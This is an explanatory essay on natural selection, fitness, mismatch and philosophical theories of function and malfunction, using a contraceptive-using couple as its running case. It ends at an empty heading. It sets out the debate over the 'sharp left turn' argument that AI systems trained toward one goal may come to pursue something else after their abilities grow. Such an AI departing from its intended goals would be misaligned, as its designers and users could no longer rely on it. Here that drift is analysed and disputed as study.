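# Whether evolution's goals bind human values, and what counts as malfunction

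## Natural selection, human values and value learning

Natural selection makes inherited traits more or less common in a population according to how well their bearers reproduce. It shaped human bodies and had a large part in shaping what humans want, including food, sex, company and the safety of their children. Yet people do many things that leave them with fewer descendants. Philosophers of biology ask whether such behaviour is a malfunction, and moral philosophers ask whether its evolutionary background gives anyone a reason to change it. Both questions also arise in artificial intelligence (AI) research, because some researchers want to build machines that learn people's values from their behaviour.

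A healthy, fertile couple in their thirties use contraception. They have thought about having children, decided not to, and are content. Has anything in them malfunctioned? Has anyone failed, and if so, by what standard? If a machine learned the couple's values from their behaviour in order to help them, should it treat their childlessness as something they value or as a mistake to correct?

Most people would answer "no", "nobody" and "leave them alone". These answers are harder to defend than to give, because they rest on claims about evolution that are easy to misstate.

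### How selection works

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009), a review, gives the example of oysters, which can release 114 million eggs in one spawning. If the population stays level, two of those eggs on average become oysters that reproduce. Which two depends heavily on chance, but any inherited difference that improves the odds will tend to be more common in the next generation. Biologists call an organism's reproductive output its fitness. Health and strength contribute to fitness only through their effect on reproduction, so selection neither favors nor disfavors a trait that lengthens life without changing the number of offspring.

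A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that 500 individuals carry variant A and 500 carry variant B, that each individual has a single parent whose variant it copies, and that A gives a 5% advantage: B-carriers leave one offspring each, A-carriers 1.05 on average. The next generation holds 525 carriers of A and 500 of B. The share of A has gone from 50% to 525/1,025, or about 51.2%. In general, if p is the share of A and s its advantage, the share one generation later is

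p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

Population geneticists call s a selection coefficient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes it as one of the standard ways to quantify selection between types. If A and B start out equally common and the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation, A makes up 62% of the population after ten generations and about 92% after fifty. The proportions change even though no individual does.

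By the same arithmetic, the process is slow compared with human history. A variant with the same advantage that starts in one person in a thousand takes about 142 generations to reach half the population, even if bad luck does not wipe it out early. At 25 years a generation, that is about 3,500 years. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago.

Counting an individual's own offspring leaves something out. A worker honeybee normally has none, yet she spends her life feeding her mother's larvae, and selection somehow produced her. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, explained how: relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help them. The condition for this now bears his name. A gene for helping can spread when

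rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene by common descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* puts r at ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins.

Now apply the rule to the couple. Suppose the woman gives up two children whom she would otherwise have raised, and puts the time and money into her sister's family. An inherited disposition to do this would spread only if the help let the sister raise more than four additional children, because ½ × 4 merely equals the cost of 2. If the couple spend the time sailing, b is zero and the inequality fails at any cost. (The rule concerns the average effects of a disposition across everyone who has it. It says nothing about the wisdom of one woman's choice.)

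Inclusive fitness is an organism's reproductive success plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's own definition starts with the offspring an individual actually has, removes the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, and then adds its own effects on those neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness, r. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) describes the result as a count of the offspring an organism causes, as opposed to those it has. If an animal has three young, one of them only because its sibling helped, and its own help gives that sibling (r = ½) one extra, its inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + ½, or 2.5. Without the subtraction, both siblings would get credit for the same offspring. Biologists still argue over the exact definition, as Rubin notes, but all versions measure reproduction rather than contentment.

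### What "evolution's goals" can mean

Hamilton wrote that organisms should evolve so that each "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters, since the calculation above doesn't involve a future state or anyone's intention. A variant became more common because its carriers had already left more offspring.

Ordinary descriptions of evolution hide this. Gregory's example is a US National Institutes of Health website, which said that when a drug stops microbes from growing, they "evolve new mechanisms to resist" it by changing their genetic structure. That makes resistance sound like a response to a need. In Gregory's corrected version, some bacteria in a large population happen to be resistant already, the drug kills the others, and the survivors' descendants make up the next population. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Selection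 also cannot spread a trait because it will be useful later, so adaptations (traits that exist because their effects helped ancestors to reproduce) always fit the conditions of past generations. Darwin conceded in 1868 that "natural selection" was in some respects a bad term, because it seems to imply conscious choice.

"Evolution's goals" is shorthand for the effects that natural selection favoured, and "favoured" means only that individuals with those effects left more descendants. Biologists constantly use this shorthand because it is convenient. It misleads when somebody says that a childless couple are thwarting evolution's purposes, because that implies evolution is an agent the couple have let down.

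### Why people want things, and what they want

Humans like sugar because ancestors who liked it got more calories and left more children. They also like it because it tastes nice. These reasons are compatible, because the first explains how the liking came to exist and the second describes what it is like to have it.

The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it, which need not include the reason the desire evolved. The couple would be pleased to learn that their contraceptive is more reliable than they had thought. If their desire for sex were really a desire for offspring, this would be bad news. The same distinction applies to parental love. The Stanford entry on altruism separates the biological notion, which concerns effects on reproduction and requires no intention, from the everyday one, which requires a conscious intention to help. A mother may love her son for his own sake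 even if the capacity for such love spread because it helped mothers' genes to spread. Saying that she really wants copies of her genes mistakes a fact about her ancestors for a hidden motive of hers. Some people may have that motive, such as a man who donates sperm as often as the clinics allow in order to leave as many descendants as possible, but it is unusual.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides turned this into a general claim that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) made the claim familiar to people who work on AI. A fitness-maximiser would keep an estimate of its reproductive success and choose whatever raised it. An adaptation-executer has inherited mechanisms, each of which responds to a limited range of cues in a way that helped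 its ancestors reproduce.

The two pictures predict different behaviour. The LessWrong entry *Adaptation executors* points out that if human taste tracked fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients should begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they do not. Yudkowsky adds that nobody who deliberately aimed at inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since one cookie barely affects fitness, but it is a fair point about a lifetime of eating them. Similarly, many birds feed any chick in their nest, which nearly always benefits kin but lets cuckoos have their young raised by other species.

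The contrast between pursuing a goal and merely executing instructions is more than verbal, because one can test what a mechanism responds to. A chess program only executes instructions, yet people readily say that it is trying to win. Its instructions include an evaluation of the position, and its moves change when that evaluation changes. Taste buds contain no evaluation of fitness that a change of diet could alter.

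People can execute adaptations by planning as well as by reflex. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that evolution produced hunger, not the specific behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which the hungry person worked out. The couple likewise worked out that contraception would serve their desires for sex, closeness and a certain sort of life. Their choice need not reflect an inherited tendency towards childlessness. Some traits are by-products of others, and a general ability to plan can produce plans that no ancestor made.

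### Mismatch

A mismatch occurs when an adaptation works as it always did but has different effects because its environment has changed. Yudkowsky's discussion of chocolate illustrates the idea, though he does not use the word, by distinguishing four things. The *cause* of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. Its *shape* is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry. Its *consequence* today may be that people eat more chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, a chain he offers as an illustration, without data. The *meaning* of eating chocolate depends on the eater's own moral philosophy. In a mismatch, the shape is intact but no longer has the reproductive benefit that led it to evolve. Losing the sense of taste after an infection is not a mismatch, because the mechanism itself has changed.

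Contraception fits the definition of mismatch well, at least for sexual desire. For most of human history, that desire led to pregnancy often enough that people reproduced without needing a separate, reliable wish for babies. Contraception prevents pregnancy but leaves the desire unchanged. Whether modern people, on balance, still do what selection favours is a contested empirical question. Philosophers of biology also disagree about what determines a trait's function, and whether a mismatch can ever be a malfunction depends on that.

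### Describing and prescribing

Everything so far has been descriptive, concerning what happens and why, whereas a normative claim gives a standard that someone has reason to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes a descriptive and a normative use of the word "morality". Scientists who ask how morality evolved are asking about observable facts, such as the human tendency to make moral judgements and to feel guilt. Someone who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers wants to know how to live, and a survey of what people believe would not answer that question. The entry holds that there is no simple way to get from explaining how morality evolved to working out what it requires.

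The couple's case shows where such a step would have to go. Consider this argument:

1. Selection favoured ancestors whose desires led them to have children.
2. The couple's desires come from those ancestors.
3. So the couple ought to have children.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. It needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do what selection favoured in their ancestors", which is normative and so cannot be established by biology alone. Biology can still matter to what people should do. If the couple wanted a child in ten years' time, that desire, together with facts about how fertility declines with age, would give them a strong reason to plan now.

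People use "malfunction", "failure" and "error" both to describe and to criticize, which makes it easy to miss the difference. Saying that a couple has low fitness reports a number, and calling that low fitness a failure makes it sound like a criticism without changing the number.

### What value learning is

Value learning means having an AI system infer what humans value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The evidence may be people's choices, their ratings of the system's answers, or what they say when asked. This approach is attractive because nobody can write a complete list of what even one household cares about, and a machine that competently pursues an incomplete list can do damage. For example, a domestic assistant whose only goal is a low grocery bill would keep buying the cheapest food, even if the household wanted more variety.

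In outline, such a system considers various hypotheses about what the couple might value, works out what each would lead them to do, gives more weight to the hypotheses that match what they did, and then acts on the best of them. Suppose it has ten years of records, with a contraceptive prescription in every month and never a cot. One hypothesis is that they value a life without children and act accordingly. Another is that they value descendants above all and go wrong, every month, about how to get them. With a suitable assumption about the error, both predict the same purchases, and another ten years of prescriptions would not tell them apart. (How far other evidence could is the inference problem of value learning.)

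So the designers need a standard for deciding which hypothesis about the couple's values is correct. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a system could forecast a gambler's every bet and still be mistaken about what he values. If the standard is what selection favoured, each prescription counts as an error, and a helpful assistant might not remind the couple when the next one is due. If the standard is what the couple want, the assistant sends the reminder, even though the records and learning method are the same.

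If whatever people do shows what they value, no one can ever make a mistake. If the woman forgot her pill one week and became pregnant, a system that avoided the choice by assuming this would have to conclude that she had wanted a baby.

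## Whether humans depart from what selection favours

Someone who says that humans depart from what selection favours may mean that people do not aim at fitness, which is a claim about their motives. They may instead mean that people's behaviour does not maximise fitness, so that people leave fewer descendants than they could have. Or they may mean that the species is doing badly, which is a claim about the size of the human population. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a man can father forty children without aiming to spread his genes, and a species can grow in number while many of its members never breed.

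Much of the recent argument comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that selecting apes for inclusive fitness did not produce humans who think in terms of it. Even once people could reason about fitness, he argued, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with calculations about fitness. Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly grow and the good behaviour it learned in training does not carry over to its new abilities.

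*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, starts from that passage. One speaker, Jacob Cannell, had just published *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), which treats human evolution as a success. The other, a user called TekhneMakre, defends Soares's view.

### What people aim at

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would find sperm donation a bargain. It takes little of his time, each child carries as many of his genes as one he raised at home, and other people do the raising. TekhneMakre points out that few men are very interested. Set out in full, the argument runs:

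1. Donating sperm would raise many men's fitness at little cost to them.
2. These men know this, or could easily work it out.
3. A man who aimed above all at fitness, and knew this, would try to donate.
4. Very few of them try.
5. So very few of them aim above all at fitness.

The donation case is better evidence than contraception because donating takes nothing from the children at home. A couple on the pill might be planning two well-fed children instead of six hungry ones, and might end up with more grandchildren that way.

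Premise 1 has a limit. Clinics need only so many sperm donors, and if every man donated, the number of babies would hardly change, so the average man would gain nothing. But men who aimed at fitness would each care about their own share, so they would queue to donate.

Cannell replies that some men go to great lengths to donate, for trivial pay or none, and that a few have committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that these men mostly count as aiming at fitness, as would women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but says there are very few of either. Cannell also argues that a brain running on about 20 watts could not work out the fitness consequences of everything it does, so the best available design was one that pursues stand-ins for fitness. This may well explain why people do not aim at fitness, but it also means conceding that they don't.

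Adoption supports the same conclusion. A stranger's child has a relatedness (r) of about zero, so rb in Hamilton's rule is also about zero however much the child gains, whereas an orphaned niece has r = ¼. An adoptive mother knows that the child does not carry her genes and loves him anyway. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, lists a desire to look after children, "including ones that are not your own", among the desires that humans evolved to have for their own sake. If that is right, she is acting on an evolved desire for the child to do well.

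Yudkowsky and Soares renewed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people care about proxies such as friendship, love and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but hardly about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a post that quotes the passage, objects that passing on traits is what it means to propagate genes. In the sense that matters to selection, a gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. A body could store several spare copies of its genome in every cell with few extra resources, but this would add no descendants, and organisms generally don't do it. So a woman who wants children who take after her already wants something close to what selection favoured. The post concludes that most people are partly aligned with selection.

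The correction is right that people can care about heredity without caring about molecules, but it establishes less than the post claims. Wanting a daughter with your laugh is different from wanting as many such daughters as possible. The post says that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, but other people's children can satisfy that wish without adding to one's own fitness. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, which someone who aimed at fitness would consider the best possible result.

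### What people do

Cannell thinks it irrelevant that many individuals leave few or no descendants, because in many species only a tiny fraction reproduce. TekhneMakre answers that it matters whether the individual could have reproduced by trying. An oyster larva that a fish eats on its second day had no better option, but a couple who use contraception did. Cannell responds that selection does not distinguish between dying young and deciding against children. That is true of selection, since both leave no offspring. But whether someone failed to maximise something depends on what they could have done, and by that standard only the couple failed.

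They are not unusual. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the figure is below 2.1, the usual estimate of what keeps a population constant, and in nearly a fifth it is below 1.4, according to a summary of the same estimates on the news site Scoop. Poverty does not explain the lowest rates. Singapore's fell to 0.87 in 2025, as bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports, although it is one of the richest countries in Asia and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. At 0.87, each generation is about 41% the size of the one before. The incentives may not make up for the money and time a child takes, so these could still be part of the explanation,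 but many Singaporeans could feed more children than they have.

A low fertility rate is not itself a departure from what selection favours, because the rate describes how a population grows, while selection depends on differences within it. A person's relative fitness falls when they have fewer children than others do. Suppose variant A, with its 5% advantage, and variant B again start with 500 carriers each. If contraception halves everyone's offspring, the next generation has on average 262.5 carriers of A and 250 of B. The share of A is about 51.2%, the same as without contraception.

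Such differences exist, and commenters on Cannell's post disagree about their consequences. One expects groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, to replace those with low fertility, so that selection corrects the trend by itself. Another doubts that selection will have time to do this, because the relevant differences are mostly cultural and culture changes much faster than gene frequencies. Selection is slow enough to support this doubt, at least over the next few centuries.

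Sotala raises a different objection, that contraception changed less than people suppose. Foragers have always limited their families, often by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. A newborn dies without constant care, so a desire for sex alone could never have produced descendants, and our ancestors must also have wanted to keep children alive. On his account, people inherited many desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. Farmers tend to want many children because children can work, while foragers want few because they must carry them from camp to camp. A modern couple who stop at one child are weighing the same desires in the same way. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted any.

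This rules out the simplest account, in which evolution relied on lust to produce children and condoms stopped that from working. It does not show that small modern families serve fitness. A forager who tries to carry two small children through the forest may lose both, so abandoning the newborn can leave her with more surviving offspring. A modern couple with enough room and food does not face that choice. If Sotala is right that the weighing has not changed, its effect on reproduction has, which makes the small family a case of mismatch. The survey is also compatible with this, because the 78% includes women who want one child and have one.

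### Humanity's numbers

Cannell considers the species instead of its individual members. If evolution's score is the number of copies of a species' genes, humanity scores more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* gives a human population of 8.3 billion for 2026, up from 2.49 billion in 1950.

He adds an argument meant to limit how far human desires can have strayed:

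1. For roughly the last ten thousand years, human brains pursuing human desires have done most of the reshaping of the world.
2. If those desires had been badly at odds with fitness, the resulting world would score badly by fitness.
3. It scores extremely well.
4. So any conflict between human desires and fitness has had little effect overall.

Premise 2 is the weak point. Farming, medicine and security help with almost any goal, and they also keep children alive, so a species that cared mainly about comfort and music might multiply for a while too. TekhneMakre says that to learn what people want, one should look at what they do when they no longer need such means. The twentieth century offers some evidence. According to StatisticsTimes, fertility fell from about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now, and life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to nearly 74. The population more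 than tripled even as people had fewer children, in large part because fewer people died early.

In the dialogue, TekhneMakre calls the growth temporary. Cannell objects that this is circular, because it assumes the catastrophe the argument is supposed to establish. Cannell wants to judge by the historical record alone, and TekhneMakre replies that what people say they want is part of that record.

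Recent demography partly supports each of them. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in a paper of August 2026, conclude that world fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. (Replacement is higher than 2.1 where many girls die before they can have children, so this need not contradict a world average slightly above 2.1.) Populations keep growing for decades after fertility drops, because large generations of young people have yet to have children. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion at the end of the century, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Judged by population size, humans are not doing badly. That will eventually change if fertility stays below replacement long after 2100, but nobody knows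 whether it will stay that low.

Population size may be the wrong measure, however. TekhneMakre objects that selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, which need not increase total numbers. TekhneMakre gives the example of a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, although every copy of it makes everyone reproduce slightly less.

As an invented example, suppose non-carriers leave 1.10 − 0.2p offspring each, where p is the share of the population that carries A, and carriers leave 0.02 more. When A is very rare, carriers leave 1.12 and non-carriers 1.10, so A spreads. When nearly everyone has it, carriers leave 0.92 and non-carriers 0.90, so it still spreads. Selection has turned a population that grew by 10% a generation into one that shrinks by 8%. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, because its carriers would leave slightly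 fewer offspring than non-carriers, even though everyone would have more offspring if it were common.

Cannell answers that selection also operates between populations, which removes some genes like A. TekhneMakre replies that selection within a species has by far the largest effect. Cannell also argues that the choice of score makes no difference because humans do well on any reasonable one.

Cannell is right that no sensible count makes humanity a failure so far. But if success is measured by relative gene frequency, it is hard to say what would count as success for a species, since human genes always make up the whole human gene pool. Comparisons with other species depend on what one counts. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that bacteria or trees arguably account for more of life than humans do. A commenter on Cannell's post proposes total body mass,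 by which cattle outrank humans because people raise them for food.

### Fitness as measure or target

Both sides of that dispute assume that selection has a target which humans hit or miss. Sotala denies it, and explains why with an example from breeding. Suppose a woman who likes pale moths owns 100 moths. There are 36 with two copies of a pale allele (one variant of a gene), 48 with one pale and one dark copy, and 16 with two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark. She breeds from all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives

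- pale: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 copies, so the allele's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45;
- dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 copies, so the allele's fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

She was selecting for paleness. It would be strange to say she was selecting for fitness, because the two fitness values only measure how strongly she favoured one allele over the other. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness.

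Sotala thinks the same holds in nature, where the equations are identical and the favoured trait keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark ones then did better, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote. Once only immune bacteria survive, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote too, and making the poison becomes an advantage again.

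*Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection. That would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Futuyma (2004) writes that natural selection is "no more than" a consistent difference in the rate at which genotypes or genes increase.

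A commenter on Sotala's post accepts the moth arithmetic but rejects the comparison between the breeder and nature. The breeder could have picked her favourite colour at random, and her choice would have determined the moths' fitness. In nature, by contrast, soot and birds determine which moths survive and breed, and that determines which colour is favoured. The favoured colour changes, but the connection with survival and reproduction remains, so it is reasonable to say that selection favours survival and reproduction.

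That seems right, and it is all that the shorthand "evolution's goals" requires. It is also compatible with Sotala's point that selection never gave humans a single goal of having surviving offspring, with everything else as a strategy for reaching it. If Sotala is right, it is no surprise that modern people lack such a goal, and they have not drifted away from it. Their behaviour can still score low by the measure of what selection favours, just as a runner's time can be slow whether or not anyone set a target.

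### What the analogy with AI training needs

Soares was making a prediction about AI, and humans were his evidence. Reduced to its premises, the argument is:

1. Selection for inclusive fitness produced humans, who pursue other things.
2. Training an AI to do X resembles selection in the respects that brought this about.
3. So an AI trained to do X may end up pursuing something else.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts premise 1, describing a "near-total misalignment" between human values and inclusive fitness, but disputes premise 2. He argues that genes set up a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates a second, the brain updates more than a billion times in twenty years, after which selection makes one small adjustment to the gene pool. Nothing in this process corrects a teenager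 who is learning something that will reduce their fitness. AI developers, however, train the model itself, and they can watch it and intervene.

Pope also denies that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then placed in the modern one. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs. Comparing them shows the effects of different training, but Soares needs a case in which one trained system meets new conditions.

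Some cases come closer to that. A woman who was 30 when the pill went on sale had acquired her desires without it, and when she began taking it, her behaviour immediately had new consequences. Pope could reply that people never stop learning, so she was still in training. But she needed no new desires to want the pill. Her case is roughly the kind that Soares's argument requires, although it is weak evidence about machines, since nobody builds them the way evolution built her.

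*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a related objection. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome could hardly guarantee that its owner will grow up with one highly abstract goal in every possible environment, whereas AI training adjusts something more like the finished brain. The post adds that researchers can now observe how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, and that even poor direct evidence of this kind outweighs a broad analogy. A commenter replies that the underlying argument never depended on evolution, which is only one example of it among others. Training a complicated system until it scores well does not reveal how it gets its score, so one cannot be confident about what it will do elsewhere.

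Sotala came to separate two conclusions that people draw from the example. The weaker is that a drive can persist when its consequences change, so training an AI to pursue a goal in one context doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal in another. He accepts this, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts something very similar. The stronger is that an AI will by default depart so far from its intended goal that catastrophe results. Sotala doesn't think human history supports this, because people still love their children and mostly want to have some. Another commenter on the 2026 post observes that humans have babies at a rate far better than chance and far worse than the optimum, and would probably call an AI with that relationship to its training signal misaligned. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how much partial success would be enough, and birth rates cannot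 settle that for AI.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had dropped the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense, because evolution is not an agent and has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre proposed two terms instead. An agent is *selection-misaligned* if a powerful process selected for X and the resulting agent pursues some Y that doesn't resemble X. It is *values-misaligned* if another agent made it and it acts against its maker's goals. Humans can be selection-misaligned with evolution but not values-misaligned with it, since evolution has no goals.

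Premise 1 needs only selection-misalignment. The argument compares humans with what selection favours in order to predict what training produces, without assuming that fitness was worth pursuing or that humans ought to have pursued it. Suppose a dictator drills recruits to hate foreigners and ends up with soldiers who care only about medals. Anyone who trains soldiers could learn about drilling from his failure without concluding that the recruits should have hated foreigners. Likewise, the childless couple could accept every premise of Soares's argument without gaining any reason to want a baby.

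## What makes a departure a malfunction

The childless couple leave no descendants, so selection does not favour what they are doing, but that does not mean any part of them is broken. A trait or device malfunctions when it cannot do what it is for, so nobody can identify a malfunction without first settling what the trait or device is for. Philosophers of biology have several theories of what traits are for, which mostly give the same answers for healthy organs but different answers for defective ones.

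### Three theories of function

Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and they pump blood because they are there. This looks circular. The *selected-effects* theory removes the circle by separating past hearts from present ones. As Buller formulates it, a certain kind of effect is the function of a present-day trait if and only if selection once favoured that trait over its rivals because it had produced effects of that kind. (Wright did not mean this. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out, he denied that "because X does Z" reduces to a claim about what things like X did in the past.)

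Garson, a philosopher of biology, uses the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Because of this effect, striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, so deterring flies is partly why zebras have stripes today. On this theory, a trait has a function because of its history, and it malfunctions when its present condition leaves it unable to perform that function.

Millikan's definition relies on history, so a heart with no ancestors has no function. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of you, the double's heart could not malfunction, even if it stopped. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. She offers the theory as a scientific definition, like "water is H2O", which imaginary cases cannot refute. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) instead defends the same theory as an analysis of the concept of function.

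Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) set out the *causal-role* theory, which concerns how a system works instead of why its parts exist. An item's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. Millikan's *Biofunctions* (2002) applies this to the water cycle, in which the function of clouds is to produce rain. The investigator can choose any capacity, so a washing machine's vibration has a function if someone wants to know why the crockery rattles on washday.

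On the causal-role theory, malfunction is impossible. A part has a causal-role function only if it can perform that function, so a valve that cannot close does not have the function of closing. Garson, following Neander, makes the same point about a crushed kneecap, which on this theory has not malfunctioned but has only stopped supporting the activities it supported before. A surgeon can still say that the kneecap used to allow the knee to extend and now does not, but the theory gives no grounds for saying that it should.

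Christopher Boorse's *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) defines malfunction statistically. A part's function is its typical contribution to the survival and reproduction of individuals in a reference class, which for Boorse is an age group of one sex of a species. A part malfunctions when its ability to make that contribution falls below the typical range. This definition doesn't depend on evolutionary history, so it suits doctors, who seldom know that history.

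The difficulty with the statistical theory is that whether your valve malfunctions depends on other people's valves. If a pollutant damaged most people's heart valves next year, leaking would be typical and so wouldn't count as a malfunction. A defender can use statistics from a longer period, but this makes malfunction depend partly on history again. Age groups cause a similar problem. If most ninety-year-olds had leaking valves, a ninety-year-old's leaking valve would count as working properly. Rare traits are also a problem. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and Garson notes that their unusual features have functions. On the statistical theory, these males either need their own reference class or count as defective.

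The selected-effects theory handles the ruffs more easily, since selection can keep a trait rare. But Christie, Brusse and colleagues think it relies on too simple a picture of selection, in which traits spread because they benefit their bearers. They think a better version would have to pay much closer attention to how evolutionary explanations work. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, though they call it the most widely accepted account of its kind.

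### Normal conditions

A desk lamp gives light when someone presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged or under water. Any claim about what a thing can do assumes suitable conditions. Defining these as the conditions in which the thing works properly would be circular, because "properly" is the word that needs explaining.

Normal conditions can't be defined as average conditions either. Millikan imagines throwing every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. On this definition, outer space would become normal for Amos, and his main remaining disposition would be to explode. Normal conditions also can't be defined as the best possible ones, since for a mouse these include a world without cats.

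Millikan's solution is historical. A *Normal* condition, which she capitalises, is one that has to appear in an explanation of how ancestors of the trait performed its function when they succeeded. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, uses sperm to show how this differs from what is statistically normal. "Sperm Normally fertilise ova" is true, although "sperm normally fertilise ova" is false, because hardly any do. Normal conditions for a sperm include an egg within reach, which was present whenever an ancestral sperm succeeded but is absent for nearly every sperm that has ever existed.

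This suggests testing for malfunction by asking whether the trait, exactly as it is, would do what it is for under Normal conditions. If it would, it was not malfunctioning. A healthy sperm that never meets an egg passes this test, but a sperm without a tail fails it.

A trait can lose an ability without malfunctioning. Adults no longer have the infant's instinct to suckle, but Sullivan-Bissett denies that this is a malfunction, since an adult's situation is not the Normal one for suckling. Philosophers disagree about other cases, such as a heart that cannot pump without a machine because radiation disturbed its development. On Millikan's view, as Sullivan-Bissett reports it, this heart fails to perform because it is the product of abNormal conditions, and Millikan has come to think that true malfunction is very rare. Sullivan-Bissett, by contrast, counts the heart as malfunctioning. If malfunction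 means inability to do what a thing is for, how the inability arose should not matter, and Sullivan-Bissett's description is better.

### What malfunction is not

Living things rarely meet the conditions they need. Millikan's examples are that most seeds land on infertile ground and most newly hatched green turtles die on their first dash to the sea. A seed on a rock has not malfunctioned, because it would grow if someone moved it to soil. A high failure rate also doesn't show that a design is bad. The male hoverfly hovers in one spot and darts after passing females so readily that he also chases pebbles and distant birds. According to *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990), the fly turns through an angle fixed by the position and speed of the image on his retina, which puts him on course to intercept anything with the size and speed of a female. He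 follows this rule just as exactly when the target is a pebble. Selection favoured a fast response over a careful one, so wasted chases are part of how the mechanism has always worked.

Mismatch also involves a sound mechanism in the wrong conditions, but the conditions are new. A grey squirrel runs in a zigzag when chased, which helps it escape a heavier predator but not a car. Hoverflies evolved among pebbles, so the fly's mistake is ordinary non-performance, whereas the squirrel's is a mismatch. The distinction matters for predicting how often a mechanism will fail, because a mismatch can make it fail far more often than it did when selection shaped it, but the mechanism isn't broken in either case.

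By-products cannot malfunction because they have no function. The heart makes a thumping noise, but hearts did not spread because they thumped, so a quiet heart that pumps well is not malfunctioning. To avoid mistaking a new use of an old ability for a by-product, Millikan describes functions in the most general terms that still explain how they work. The digestive system's function is to digest carbohydrates, not the particular foods that ancestors ate, so it does its job on Fritos and Coke. Similarly, if selection favoured human planning because it found means to people's ends, then the couple's planning performed its function when it found them a contraceptive, even though none of their ancestors planned this way.

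A trait can fail to maximise fitness without malfunctioning. The function of a heart valve is to stop blood flowing backwards, and a valve that does this performs its function fully, even if a better design would have let its owner live longer and have another child. Most men never try to donate sperm and so miss a chance to increase their fitness, but all their organs and desires may be doing what they did for the men's ancestors. A malfunction can also increase fitness. A man whose faulty heart valve keeps him out of a war may have more children than his healthy brother who dies in it.

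### A valve, a moth and a contraceptive

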